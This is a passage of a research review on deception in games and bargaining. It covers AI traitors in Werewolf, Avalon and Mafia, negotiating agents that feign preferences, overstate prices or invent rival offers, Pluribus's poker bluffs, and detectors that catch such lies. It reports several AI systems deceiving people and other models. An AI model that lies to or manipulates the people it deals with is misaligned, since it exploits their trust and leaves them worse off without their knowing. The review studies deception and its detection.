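Here p is the probability that the mafia win, m is how well the mafioso deceives, d is how well the detective reveals the truth, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between m and d. If m is one unit higher than d, the mafia win 73% of games when v is 1 and 88% when v is 2. If v is 0, the villager is guessing and the mafia win half of games. A more responsive villager is therefore easier to fool when the mafioso is better at deceiving than the detective is at revealing the truth.

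The formula predicted results for held-out combinations of models. It helps explain why a traitor's win rate in AI-only games can't be assumed to hold against people. Replacing the AI villager with a person changes v, and replacing the detective changes d, even if the AI traitor writes the same messages.

### What games among AIs can measure

Agarwal and colleagues tried to measure how often models lie and how well other models notice. Werewolves won 70 of their 100 Werewolf games, villagers won ten, and 20 had no winner. The researchers report that the other agents' judgements had a precision of 72% and a recall of 48% when compared with the speakers' own labels. They conclude that the agents were cautious but usually right when they suspected a lie.

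Precision was high mostly because so many statements counted as lies. Speakers labelled 69.4% of their own statements as deceptive, so an agent that distrusted every statement would have had about 69% precision and 100% recall. The published counts show that agents flagged 57% of the deceptive statements (not 48%) and 44% of the honest ones, so they could tell the two apart only slightly.

Agarwal and colleagues also give conflicting figures for how often the werewolves lied. Their summary puts it at 31% of turns, but in their breakdown by role, werewolves labelled 56 of their own 74 statements (76%) as deceptive. Villagers, who have much less to hide, labelled 107 of 150 (71%) as deceptive. The researchers explain that villagers often counted hedging and cautious omissions as deception. If so, the labels don't separate a werewolf's lies from a villager's caution, and neither figure reliably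 estimates how often models lie.

The agents' suspicions weren't much use for finding werewolves either. On average, they rated the werewolves (53%) less suspicious than the Doctor (61%) and the Seer (55%), who both looked dishonest because they had reasons to withhold information.

Games among AIs can't measure how well people detect deception, but they can sometimes predict how an AI will do against people. Xu and colleagues' trained agent won 70% of its games as a werewolf among copies of itself and 67% among people. The plain language model did worse in both settings. DeepRole won 65.6% of its games as a spy among copies of itself and 67.4% among people.

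These results suggest that researchers can screen agents in AI-only games before they recruit people. The games can also reveal agents' habits worth testing on people, such as leaking their reasoning or waiting before sabotaging a mission as a traitor. But similar win rates don't show that people and models suspect the same players, or for the same reasons.

### An experiment that would compare them

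To find out whether AI traitors are harder to catch than human ones, researchers would need to test the same people against both. Xu and colleagues came closest, because each of their teams played both with and without an AI. Their game logs list every vote, so a simple first step would be to count the votes against the AI werewolves and the human ones.

A new experiment could randomly assign one traitor's seat to a person or an AI, fill the other seats with people, and not tell the players which kind of traitor they have. A limit on message length and a typing delay would keep an AI from standing out just because it writes more or faster. After each day, every player would privately name the most likely traitor, since public votes can be strategic. A separate set of games, in which players know which of them is the AI, would show how much disclosure affects detection.

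The AI would also have to play a bystander in some games, because people may vote against it whatever its role, as they seem to have done with ReAct. Suppose people accuse an AI in 50% of the games in which it is a traitor and 45% of those in which it is a bystander, while they accuse a human in 40% and 15%. People would catch the AI traitor more often, but the AI would be hiding its role better, because people accuse it almost as often when it is a bystander.

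Such an experiment would need many more games than anyone has run. To have an 80% chance of finding a drop in the detection rate from 50% to 40%, researchers would need about 385 human traitors and 385 AI traitors, and more if the same people played repeatedly. Xu and colleagues had 100 games in which their trained agent played a werewolf among people, and Serrino and colleagues had 43 in which DeepRole was the only bot and played a spy.

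## Do people notice when an AI misleads them in bargaining or bluffs at cards?

Researchers know much more about what people lose when they bargain with an AI than about whether people notice being misled. In the study that came closest to testing whether they notice, people trusted a lying opponent as much as an honest one that made the same offer, and they accepted the liar's offer more often. Poker professionals have also found a good program's bluffs very hard to read, though for a different reason.

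In two-party bargaining, each side knows what the goods are worth to itself but has to guess what they are worth to the other. A bargainer can lie about how much it wants something, the worst price it would accept, or a rival offer.

### How pretending to want something pays off

*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) describes a man and a woman dividing three apples and three oranges. Each piece of fruit is worth $5 to the man. Each apple is worth $10 to the woman, and oranges are worth nothing to her. If both are honest, each can leave with $20 worth of fruit. But the woman could claim to like all the fruit equally, ask for the apples, and give up the oranges as if that were a concession.

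| | Honest deal | Deal after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| The man | 3 oranges and 1 apple, worth $20 | 3 oranges, worth $15 |
| The woman | 2 apples, worth $20 | 3 apples, worth $30 |

The man thinks they have split the fruit evenly, so he has no reason to feel cheated. Negotiators tend to assume that the other side wants what they want, which makes this lie easy to believe. Gratch and colleagues suggest that he could test her claim by offering to take the apples and leave her the oranges. If she really liked all the fruit equally, she would have no reason to refuse.

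People use a similar trick on one another. When both sides want the same outcome on an issue, one sometimes pretends to want the opposite, then gives way in return for something else. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997) found that participants did this in 28% of laboratory negotiations and benefited from it.

Gratch and colleagues tested whether people see through such lies by asking 75 people to imagine dividing a basket of fruit and showing them a scripted conversation with an opponent. Everyone received the same offer, but the opponent lied about its preferences, stated them honestly, or didn't reveal them.

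| Opponent | Accepted the offer | Fairness of the offer (1 to 5) | Trust in the opponent (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Was honest | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| Revealed nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

People facing the honest opponent could see that it was keeping the better share, and many refused the offer. People facing the liar also judged the offer sensibly, but from false information. Trust ratings were almost the same in all three groups, so the lie didn't visibly reduce trust in the liar, though groups of about 25 people are too small to rule out a modest difference. The test was also easy for the liar because participants had no money at stake and couldn't ask questions.

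### An agent that learned the trick

The best-known case of an AI using this trick on people comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). Its agent and a person had to divide a few books, hats and balls. The whole collection was worth ten points to each side, but the two sides valued the items differently, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

The agent first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. It then practised against a fixed copy of itself and adjusted its behaviour to score higher. Its strongest version also drafted ten candidates for each message, simulated how the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the best expected score. Lewis and colleagues point out that imitation alone makes lies unlikely, because the people in the data were mostly honest. A planner that selects messages only by expected score will lie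 whenever a lie scores best.

In their example, the agent valued only the two hats, at five points each. The person valued each of the four books at one point, each hat at two, and the ball at two. The agent offered the ball in return for everything else, and the person refused. The agent then offered the books as well, which were worth nothing to it, and kept the hats. The person accepted and got six points to the agent's ten.

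The lie may not have lost this person any points. Splitting the hats would have given the person eight points and the agent five, but an honest agent could reasonably have insisted on both hats. The person wasn't entirely truthful either, and turned down the first offer by claiming the ball was worth nothing to them.

Lewis and colleagues told the human players they were bargaining with other people, and report that few seemed to realise this was untrue. They don't say how many did, how often the agent feigned interest, or whether anyone felt misled. The nearest measure they give is how people responded to the agent's bargaining.

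| Person's partner | Reached a deal | Person's average score in agreed deals | Person's average score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that only imitated people | 76.5% | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Agent that practised and planned | 57.2% | 7.1 | 4.2 |

People lost most of those 1.6 points by failing to reach a deal. Lewis and colleagues attribute this to the agent's stubbornness: it tended to rephrase the same demand, and some people chose to get no points rather than give in. These people had noticed that their partner was unreasonable, but they may not have known it was pretending.

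### Bargaining with language models

More recent experiments pit people against much stronger bargainers. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students who had just taken a negotiation course negotiated the sale of a property to GPT-5. The buyer's limit was $200,000 above the seller's, so they were bargaining over how to split that amount. In 68 balanced sessions, students got 39.7% of it on average and GPT-5 got 60.3%. In 40 sessions about a job offer with several terms, students got 53.8%, but the difference from an even split could be due to chance.

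These results show what the students earned, not whether they believed GPT-5, so we can't tell how much of their $41,000 disadvantage came from lies. Zhu and colleagues measured lying in negotiations between models, using a judge model to compare each message with the sender's private instructions. When haggling over a price with the help of a planning aid, GPT-5 told about one lie in every eight messages, while GPT-4.1 told five times as many. In the multi-issue negotiations, models that lied more than their opponents got only slightly better deals.

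Zhu and colleagues also had a second judge, GPT-5.2, rate each negotiator's integrity, reliability and conduct. It couldn't see the private instructions, so it judged the negotiators' messages much as a human opponent would. In multi-issue negotiations without the planning aid, models that lied more tended to get better ratings, with a correlation of about 0.8 across the 13 models' published averages. GPT-5.2 itself lied about once every three messages and got the best rating, while Grok 3 Mini lied about once every 32 and got the worst.

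Lying probably didn't cause the better ratings. Stronger models tended to lie more in these negotiations, and they may also have written more considerate messages. In price haggling with the planning aid, models that lied more were rated somewhat worse (a correlation of about −0.5). The ratings matched those of human annotators fairly well (a correlation of 0.73), but the annotators were reading transcripts and had no stake in the outcome.

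Models lie in several ways when they bargain with one another. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes a seller, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, that would have accepted $1.29 but offered $1.95 as a "fair price". Sellers also lied outright about the lowest price they would take, though they gained little from it. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), some models, most often OpenAI's o4-mini, invented rival offers. A person could ask to see a rival offer in writing, but couldn't check the lowest price a seller would accept.

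What people earn in bargaining is a poor substitute for asking them what they noticed. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people and AI agents can do about equally well overall even when they bargain very differently. The researchers left how people perceive and trust AI negotiators to later work. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain live with either a person or a GPT-based agent, and they also write that little is known about how people respond to such agents.

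People can also fail to notice a loss when nobody has lied to them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In some versions of the market, about half the employees had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. But employees rated the two models' deals about equally fair, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Anthropic didn't study deception, but the result suggests that people's satisfaction with a deal is a poor way to detect deception, since they can be content because they don't know what else was possible.

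One project seems to show people resisting AI deception easily. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports on So Long Sucker, a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed so that players have to betray one another to win. In early 2026, members of the public completed 605 games, each against three AIs, and won 88.4% of them, compared with 25% expected by chance. Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7% of its games against people, although it had won 70% of the longest games among AIs, partly by offering to keep allies' chips in an "alliance bank" and then not returning them.

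The project's data don't support its conclusion that AI deception works on AIs but not on people. The phrase "alliance bank" appeared only seven times in the games with people, so those games barely tested the trick. The AIs also aimed 86% of their attacks at one another, compared with about 67% if they had chosen evenly among their three opponents. The project itself attributes the human wins to this infighting rather than to better lie detection, and it did not ask the players which messages they believed.

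### Why a good poker bluff can't be read

A poker player bluffs by betting on a weak hand as if it were strong. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a program makes a final bet of $100. Its opponent has a middling hand, which beats a bluff but loses to a strong hand. Calling costs the opponent $100 and wins $200 if the program is bluffing. If a share q of the program's bets are bluffs, a call earns on average:

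q × $200 − (1 − q) × $100

This is zero when the program bluffs with q equal to one third, so the opponent gains nothing by calling more or folding more. Knowing the rate doesn't help, because the program bets the same amount with strong and weak hands and chooses at random when to bluff, so the bet itself gives no sign of a bluff.

A program that bluffs at the wrong rate is easier to beat. If half its bets are bluffs, each call earns $50 on average, so an opponent who notices this can profit by calling without knowing which bets are bluffs.

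Carnegie Mellon University worked with Facebook to develop Pluribus, a program that plays six-player Texas hold'em. Darren Elias, a poker professional who helped test an early version, told the Las Vegas Sun that "you could find holes in the way it played". Among other flaws, it bluffed too often. The researchers then modified and retrained it.

In 2019, Pluribus beat Elias and another champion, Chris Ferguson, who each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it. It also beat 13 professionals, who played it five at a time over 10,000 hands. It won the equivalent of about $5 a hand against five people, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Elias said that it now seemed superhuman. Ferguson's comment is more relevant to detection. WordDisk's *Pluribus (poker bot)* quotes him as saying, "It's really hard to pin him down on any kind of hand." Both comments are impressions and don't measure how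 many bluffs the players caught. With six players, Pluribus lacks the strong theoretical guarantees that the simple calculation above might suggest, so its success is evidence that the approach works in practice.

Bluffing with a bet differs from lying in words. Poker players know that some bets are bluffs, and a good opponent can have an accurate idea of how many. A bluff works by keeping the opponent unsure, whereas a seller who lies about the lowest acceptable price wants the buyer to be sure of something false. Words also give the listener more to check, because the listener can compare a claim with the facts and the speaker's earlier statements, while a bet is little more than a number.

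Liar's Poker falls somewhere in between. Players hold hidden digits and make bids about everyone's hands combined, such as "four 2s", which the others can challenge. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes an AI player for this game. A bid can be false, like a spoken lie, but counting the digits shows whether it is true.

### What the deceived person finds out

When a game of Mafia or Werewolf ends, the players learn who the traitors were. Someone who trusted a werewolf can look back at what it said and work out what they missed. In Diplomacy, players find out about a broken promise of support as soon as the orders are revealed.

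A buyer who overpays because a seller lied may be pleased with the deal and never learn how low the seller would have gone. A poker player who folds to a bluff doesn't normally see the opponent's cards either. But players do see the cards at the end of some rounds, and over thousands of hands they can learn how often an opponent bluffs, as Elias apparently did.

Bargaining experiments therefore need to measure suspicion directly. Researchers know each side's true values, so they could ask participants which of the opponent's claims were false and check the answers. They would have to ask before revealing the values, and include some honest opponents to measure how often people wrongly suspect a lie. Showing participants the values after each of several negotiations could also test whether they get better at catching lies once they learn which ones they believed.

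## Which clues work, and does comparing words with actions help?

Players of Avalon and Diplomacy can compare what people say with how they vote, which teams they choose and whether they keep their promises. Programs that use this evidence find traitors and lies more reliably than programs that rely mostly on the messages, but there is much less evidence about how well people use these clues. In a price negotiation, a buyer usually has nothing to check a seller's claimed lowest price against.

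### How quest results change the odds

In the Avalon puzzle about Eve, two of five players are Evil, and two parties fail their quests: first Alice and Bob, then Carol and Dave. Each failed party must include an Evil player, so one of Alice and Bob is Evil, and so is one of Carol and Dave. Each of those four players therefore has a 50% chance of being Evil, and Eve cannot be Evil. Rahimirad and colleagues report that two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got this wrong. The answer they quote gives every player, including Eve, a 50% chance of being Evil.

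Successful quests also change the odds, but less decisively, because an Evil player may let a quest succeed to avoid suspicion. The puzzle assumes that an Evil player fails a quest 70% of the time. Suppose Alice and Carol succeed on a third quest. If Bob and Dave are the Evil pair, success was certain. If one of Alice and Carol is Evil, that player chose to let the quest succeed, and if both are Evil, both chose to.

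| Evil pair | Chance that the third quest succeeds | Probability of this pair afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bob and Dave | 1 | 59% |
| Alice and Dave | 0.3 | 18% |
| Bob and Carol | 0.3 | 18% |
| Alice and Carol | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 5% |

Alice's chance of being Evil has fallen from 50% to 23%, and Bob's has risen to 77%, although Bob did nothing in the third round.

Rahimirad and colleagues built GRAIL, an Avalon player that updates its beliefs in roughly this way in six-player games. It uses a factor graph, a network that links unknown facts, here the players' roles, to the rules and evidence that bear on them. One rule excludes any set of roles without exactly two Evil players. A small neural network also estimates the probability that each player is Evil from the parties, votes and quest results so far. It learned this from more than 100,000 human games, without the chat, so GRAIL doesn't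 need a fixed figure like 70%.

GRAIL then passes these estimates along the links of the network until the estimates stop changing. For each player, it compares the most plausible set of roles in which that player is Evil with the most plausible set in which they are Good. Because exactly two players are Evil, stronger evidence against Bob and Dave makes everyone else seem more likely to be Good.

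GRAIL uses a language model to handle the chat. Given the chat and GRAIL's current belief about a player, the model outputs whether that belief should be higher, lower or the same. GRAIL converts this output into a small adjustment to the belief, and gives the adjustment more weight as the game goes on. The researchers didn't have the model output a probability because language models often handle numbers badly. GRAIL always approves the first party. After that, it approves a party only if it rates every member as more likely Good than Evil.

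### GRAIL against human traitors

Rahimirad and colleagues tested GRAIL with 44 college students in 15 sessions. In each game, two people played Evil, and one person played Good alongside three AI players. Each group played one game with GRAIL and one with agents running on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, in varying order. One session was a person short, so a fourth AI player took the empty place.

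To hide the AI players from the students, the researchers ran two groups at once, so six people sat in the room for a six-player game. They also split the AI's messages into sentences and sent each one after a delay of five to seven seconds.

The Good side won 67% of its 15 games with GRAIL and 27% of its 15 games with o4-mini. The difference had a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. GRAIL was probably the better player, but with so few games, the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

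GRAIL also judged proposed parties better than people did. The researchers treated each vote on a party as a prediction of whether it contained an Evil player, and GRAIL's F1 score was significantly higher than the human players' (p = 0.007). This probably exaggerates the difference in judgement, because five rejected parties in a row lose the game for the Good side, so a sensible person may approve a party they distrust. The students were also novices, and each game had at most one person on the Good side to compare with GRAIL.

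The Evil players, who knew everyone's role, rated how helpful the Good players' comments were to the Good team. GRAIL's comments averaged 3.88 out of 5, the human Good players' 3.57 and the o4-mini agents' 2.95.

In this study, GRAIL tried to detect human traitors, so the results don't measure how well people catch a deceptive AI. They do suggest that the record of play contains evidence that novice players miss.

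### Does the evidence come from the record or the talk?

The researchers removed GRAIL's parts one at a time in games against AI opponents, and the full version did better than either reduced one. Without the graph, its results fell sharply with smaller language models. Without the language part's judgements, it won 75% of its games even with the smallest model, which had 8 billion parameters. The record of parties, votes and results was therefore enough to play well against AI traitors.

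Small models were also worse at finding Evil players from what they said. When the researchers counted "higher" as an accusation, the model with 8 billion parameters had an F1 score of 0.47, and the one with 405 billion had 0.73. GRAIL judges five other players, two of them Evil, so accusing everyone would score 0.57. Giving more weight to the small model's judgement made GRAIL's beliefs less accurate, while giving more weight to the large model's judgement left their accuracy about the same.

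Talk can also mislead a capable model. When Llama models played without the graph, the 405-billion-parameter model won less often than the 70-billion-parameter one. Its Good players tended to comply when an Evil player asked to join the party.

However, the language part changed GRAIL's beliefs more when the traitors were human than when they were AI. Rahimirad and colleagues infer that conversation is more important evidence when the traitors are human. GRAIL was also less certain who the human traitors were, even late in the game, although the AI traitors' instructions may partly explain this difference.

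Quest results alone rarely identify both Evil players in Avalon. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 250 five-player games in which language models wrote the dialogue. Given what one Good player knew, the quest results left only one possible Evil pair in 12 games. In the other 238, picking at random among the pairs that fitted the results would be right 28.9% of the time. The models, which also used the dialogue in their written reasoning, named the right pair in 221 of those 238 games (92.9%).

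Saad and colleagues attribute this improvement to the dialogue, but their method makes it look too large. They generated two pieces of reasoning for each round, and a judge model that was given the true roles often broke ties in favour of the one closer to the truth. The reasoning could also use votes and team choices, which the 28.9% figure leaves out. The dialogue was probably easier to interpret than human talk, because the models that wrote it followed tactics assigned partly by role, including some only for Evil players.

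Detection was harder with human players. Saad and colleagues trained a small model on these artificial games, and it named exactly the right pair of traitors in 18 of 25 new ones. Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18 and GPT-5.6 Sol got 16, while random guessing would get about four. In 20 games between people, whose dialogue was less like its training data, the trained model got seven right, compared with two expected by chance.

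### When innocent players get the record wrong

The simplest way to compare words with actions is to look for false statements about what has happened in the game. Ines caught Nadia this way in the invented Mafia game, by scrolling back to Nadia's vote against Leo. But a false statement is evidence of guilt only if innocent players usually describe past events accurately, and AI players often don't.

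Rahimirad and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for factual errors in the messages of Good AI players, who had no reason to lie about the record. Its labels matched human ones on 95 of 100 test messages. GRAIL made errors in 9% of its messages with the largest Llama model and in 25% with the smallest. The full DeepSeek-R1, playing without a graph, made errors in 20%. In one example, Kira complains that the last quest failed with Jane in the party, although only Paul and Sam had gone.

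A person who treated every such error as a lie would accuse many innocent AI players. The remark about Jane could be a mistake just as easily as an attempt to frame her. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, which would make their false statements better evidence of deception.

### Does the earlier conversation help?

A player who can't prove a statement false from the record might still notice that it doesn't fit what the speaker said earlier. Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (*Looking Into The Past*, 2026) tested whether earlier chat helps a program detect deceptive messages. They used 2,384 messages from 20 Avalon games between people, and 18% of the messages were deceptive. Players on the good team may deceive too, especially Merlin.

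Clay and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that is now well behind the best, whether each message was true or deceptive. Its accuracy was 37.8% when it saw only the message and 69.5% when it also saw all the earlier chat. They conclude that context improves detection, but both scores are below the 82% that answering "true" every time would have achieved.

Their figures for balanced accuracy show what changed. This measure averages the share of true messages and the share of deceptive messages that a program labels correctly, so guessing gets 50% however rare deception is. Gemini's balanced accuracy only rose from 52.0% to 52.5%. Working back from the two measures gives this breakdown:

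| | Message alone | With the earlier chat |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive messages that Gemini caught | about 74% | about 26% |
| True messages that Gemini wrongly called deceptive | about 70% | about 21% |
| Share of Gemini's accusations that were right | about 19% | about 21% |

The earlier chat made Gemini more trusting but not noticeably better at telling lies from truth. Random accusations would have been right 18% of the time, because 18% of the messages were deceptive, and Gemini's were hardly more accurate in either condition. Different instructions didn't help much either. On a sample with equal numbers of true and deceptive messages, Gemini scored between 51% and 55%.

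Context might still help despite this result. Gemini received the chat but not a record of the votes and quests, so it had little chance to compare words with actions. A stronger model might also use the chat better. Clay and colleagues also report struggling to label the messages accurately, which suggests that some deception in Avalon is hard to detect even for people who can see the whole game.

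### Offers that are too good to be true

In Diplomacy, a player who waits to see whether a neighbour keeps a promise may lose territory if the neighbour breaks it. The detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues described in *Should I Trust You?* uses the position on the board to estimate in advance whether the neighbour has a reason to break the promise.

The program first extracts the proposal from a message, meaning the orders the sender wants from the recipient and the orders the sender promises in return. Then it uses the part of Cicero that estimates how well each player will do after a given set of moves. It calculates three values, whose names come from the language of scams:

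- Bait is how much the recipient would gain by accepting the proposal, if the sender kept the promise.
- Switch is how much worse off the recipient would be, having accepted, if the sender broke the promise.
- Edge is how much the sender, when planning to break the promise, would gain from the recipient's accepting it.

In Wongkamjan and colleagues' example, Austria asks its ally Italy to support an Austrian unit in Serbia, supposedly against a Turkish attack. Italy's alternative is to attack Vienna. The bait, which is how much Italy would gain by helping Austria instead of attacking it if Austria stays put, is 0.054 on Cicero's scale. But Austria is secretly planning to take Trieste. The switch, which is how much Italy would lose from this betrayal, is 0.102, about twice the bait. The edge, which is Austria's extra gain if the deception works, is small, at 0.011.

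Finally, a classifier combines the three values with a numerical summary of the message's wording to estimate the probability that the message is a lie. The researchers trained it on messages from Peskov and colleagues' human games, then compared it with the earlier neural network and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 other messages, 8% of which were lies. The figures for people come from the two test games in Peskov and colleagues' study, where lies were about as common.

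| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who received the messages | 25% | 20% | 0.225 |
| Earlier neural network | 26% | 17% | 0.207 |
| Llama, asked whether the message is a lie | 10% | 55% | 0.161 |
| Llama, comparing the proposal with Cicero's predicted orders | 15% | 7% | 0.090 |
| Classifier with bait, switch and edge | 95% | 24% | 0.380 |
| The same classifier, after people corrected the extracted proposals | 96% | 30% | 0.457 |

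The new classifier's one false alarm was about Germany, which promised not to interfere with a Russian attack and kept its word, although it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia. The three values measure whether a player would gain from lying, but the player may still choose to be honest.

Comparing words with actions doesn't always work, as Llama's second result shows. In that test, the program flagged a message when at least half the relevant orders differed from the ones Cicero predicted for the sender. But a Diplomacy player usually has several sensible moves, so differing from Cicero's prediction is weak evidence of lying. Llama also misread orders. When asked directly about a truthful French promise of support, it mistook a predicted order to stay in Munich for an attack on Germany and concluded that France was contradicting itself.

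The 95% precision may not hold for new players. The training and test messages came from the same twelve games, so the classifier could have learned habits of particular players. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran it on a larger collection of webDiplomacy games, which includes messages from both people and Cicero. It flagged 1.4% of the messages, and reviewers who compared the flagged proposals with the orders that followed found that 73% of the flags were right, still far better than the 28% for Llama's comparison with predicted orders. But the 73% covers human and AI senders together, so it doesn't show how well the method detects an AI's lies.

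Because the three values depend on the board and not on style, they should be as useful against a fluent AI as against a clumsy one. But they do not help with lies that contain no proposal, which made up most of the lies the classifier missed.

### What people seem to go by

People respond to how consistent a player's story is, though not always in a way that helps them. Eger and Martens tested this in *A Study of AI Agent Commitment in One Night Ultimate Werewolf* (2019), using a short version of Werewolf with one night, one discussion and one vote. Some roles can swap other players' cards during the night, so a player may change sides without knowing it.

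Seventy-one people each played up to three online games, each with four AI players. Everyone took turns choosing from a fixed set of statements for seven rounds. The AIs chose statements that would lead others to believe something useful to the AIs, such as that they were villagers. The "fanatical" type of AI never changed its plan, the "capricious" type chose the best plan anew each turn, and the "balanced" type changed only when it found a better plan. After each game, the players marked which of one AI's statements they had believed at the time, and which had made strategic sense.

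The three types of AI had similar average scores, but the scores were spread differently. People tended to believe either everything a fanatical AI said or none of it, while fewer games with the balanced AI fell at either extreme. Sticking stubbornly to a story apparently convinces people until something contradicts it, and then they stop believing any of it.

Eger and Martens didn't compare people's beliefs with the truth, so their results don't show whether consistency helped anyone detect a lie. Consistency is a poor guide in this game because players' roles can change. For example, Anna might start as a werewolf, then hear Brian say that he swapped her card with Carol's. If she believed him, she would think she was now a villager and have good reason to change her story, while a werewolf with a prepared lie could repeat it until the vote.

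The players also noticed when votes didn't match words. Between 21 and 26 people commented on each type of AI. Nine said the capricious AI's voting confused them, compared with seven for the balanced AI and one for the fanatical one. The researchers think the votes were confusing because the AIs based them on private estimates of the roles that they had only partly shared. The mismatch was real, but it came from the AI's poor communication, and an honest AI would have produced it too.

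Words influence people even when they contain no special information about the speaker's role. In *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance*, West and Fendt (2025) added speech to DeepRole, an Avalon program that played silently. Every bot, including the traitors, chose its remarks as if it were a loyal player with no secret knowledge, so a traitor's team choices and votes were better evidence of its role than its remarks.

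Thirty students each played three games with four of these bots, and 73% agreed that the bots' remarks had influenced their own choices and votes. Following the remarks wasn't necessarily a mistake, since they were reasonable interpretations of the game record. But some loyal students approved teams that were mathematically certain to contain a traitor. The students were mostly beginners, and only one had played more than 25 games of Avalon. Several said it was hard to play without seeing faces, although the other players were bots.

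The traitor bots' votes did offer a clue. If players reject five teams in a row, the traitors win, so a loyal player should approve the fifth team. DeepRole's traitors were too quick to reject that team, but its loyal players occasionally rejected it too. A student who knew the rule could therefore have treated a rejection as useful evidence, though not proof. West and Fendt don't report how often anyone did.

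| Clue | What is known about people | What is known about programs |
|---|---|---|
| Quest results, teams and votes | People use them, but novices miss even certain conclusions | GRAIL's graph could play well against AI traitors with these alone |
| Broken promises | Some Diplomacy players stopped believing a neighbour who had broken two | A program can find them by checking orders, with many errors |
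| Consistency of a story | It affects what people believe, but nobody has shown that it helps them catch lies | Earlier chat barely improved Gemini's detection |
| How much a player talks | Mafia players voted more often against people who wrote a lot | Not tested here as a sign of lying |
| Whether an offer is too good | Nobody has measured it | The classifier that used it was right 95% of the time on human games |

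Wongkamjan and colleagues write that skilled Diplomacy players learn to recognise offers that are too good to be true. This is plausible, but only their program has been shown to do it. They hope to show its warnings to people during live games, though players could still misuse them. The program's alarms can be trusted, but it misses three lies in four, so the lack of an alarm is very weak evidence that a message is honest.

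## What do games reveal that judging written statements does not?

Players of Avalon and Diplomacy can judge each other by their votes, promises and moves. In most psychological research on lie detection, people instead read or watch finished statements and rate each one as true or false, without being able to question the speaker. Games add questions, consequences and evidence, but not all of these additions make lies easier to catch, and some make people more trusting.

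### The usual experiment

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 messages from 16 strangers. Each message lasted about 52 seconds, and usually half of them were lies.

The judges averaged 54% accuracy, with 61% for truths and 47% for lies. No group of judges averaged more than 73%, and police officers, psychiatrists and other professionals did no better than others who judged the same messages. People did about as well with a written transcript as with video and sound, so the lack of faces and voices in a text game probably matters little.

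These experiments leave out much of what exposes lies in ordinary life. Bond and DePaulo point out that people describing how they discovered a lie rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. Judges in the experiments had to decide immediately, and only about 12% of the groups had a special incentive to be right.

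*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) examines whether people look for the wrong signs or whether lies give off too few. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, report its conclusion that people mostly rely on valid signs, but the signs are weak. If that is right, people need better evidence more than they need more skill at spotting signs, and games can provide that evidence.

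### Statements written by an AI

Researchers have recently run similar studies with text from language models. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news articles from 1,054 people. The participants couldn't reliably tell machine-written articles from human ones, even when the model had only about 7 billion parameters. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor language models could tell real product reviews from fake ones written by a language model.

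Both studies mainly test whether people can identify machine-written text, which differs from detecting lies because a machine can write a true article. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, came closer to testing lie detection. Language models can write explanations that make false information look justified or true information look doubtful. In a preregistered experiment, such explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The experiment didn't measure a detection rate, but people who had seen through an explanation would have had little reason to change their minds.

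In live play, people sometimes notice a weak model that would pass in a static study. Most of the Mafia players in Eckhaus and colleagues' experiment identified an AI with 8 billion parameters, about the size of the smallest models that fooled Loth and colleagues' readers. The Mafia agent had to keep up a chat with real people, which a model writing a news article doesn't have to do. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed. The Mafia players also did no better than chance against a larger model.

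### Putting the scores on one scale

Bond and DePaulo's 54% accuracy and the F1 scores from Diplomacy can't be compared directly, because half the messages in a typical static study are lies and very few Diplomacy messages are. In the games with Cicero, senders marked 45 of the 2,276 messages between human players (2%) as lies.

Suppose judges from the static studies had received these messages and behaved as they did in the laboratory, doubting 47% of the lies and 39% of the truths:

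Lies caught = 0.47 × 45 ≈ 21

Honest messages wrongly suspected = 0.39 × 2,231 ≈ 870

| | Static judges, at a 2% base rate | Diplomacy players in the Cicero games |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught, out of 45 | 21 | 5 |
| Honest messages wrongly suspected, out of 2,231 | 870 | 157 |
| Accuracy over all messages | 61% | 91% |
| Precision | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Recall | 47% | 11% |
| F1 score | 0.045 | 0.048 |
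| Accuracy if half the messages were lies | 54% | 52% |

The static judges' 54% accuracy converts to an F1 score of 0.045, almost the same as the players'. The players were 91% accurate only because they rarely suspected anyone.

The conversion assumes that people are equally suspicious no matter how common lies are. Bond and DePaulo doubt this because people have some idea of how much lying to expect in a given situation. Bond and DePaulo also expect liars to choose situations where people are trusting.

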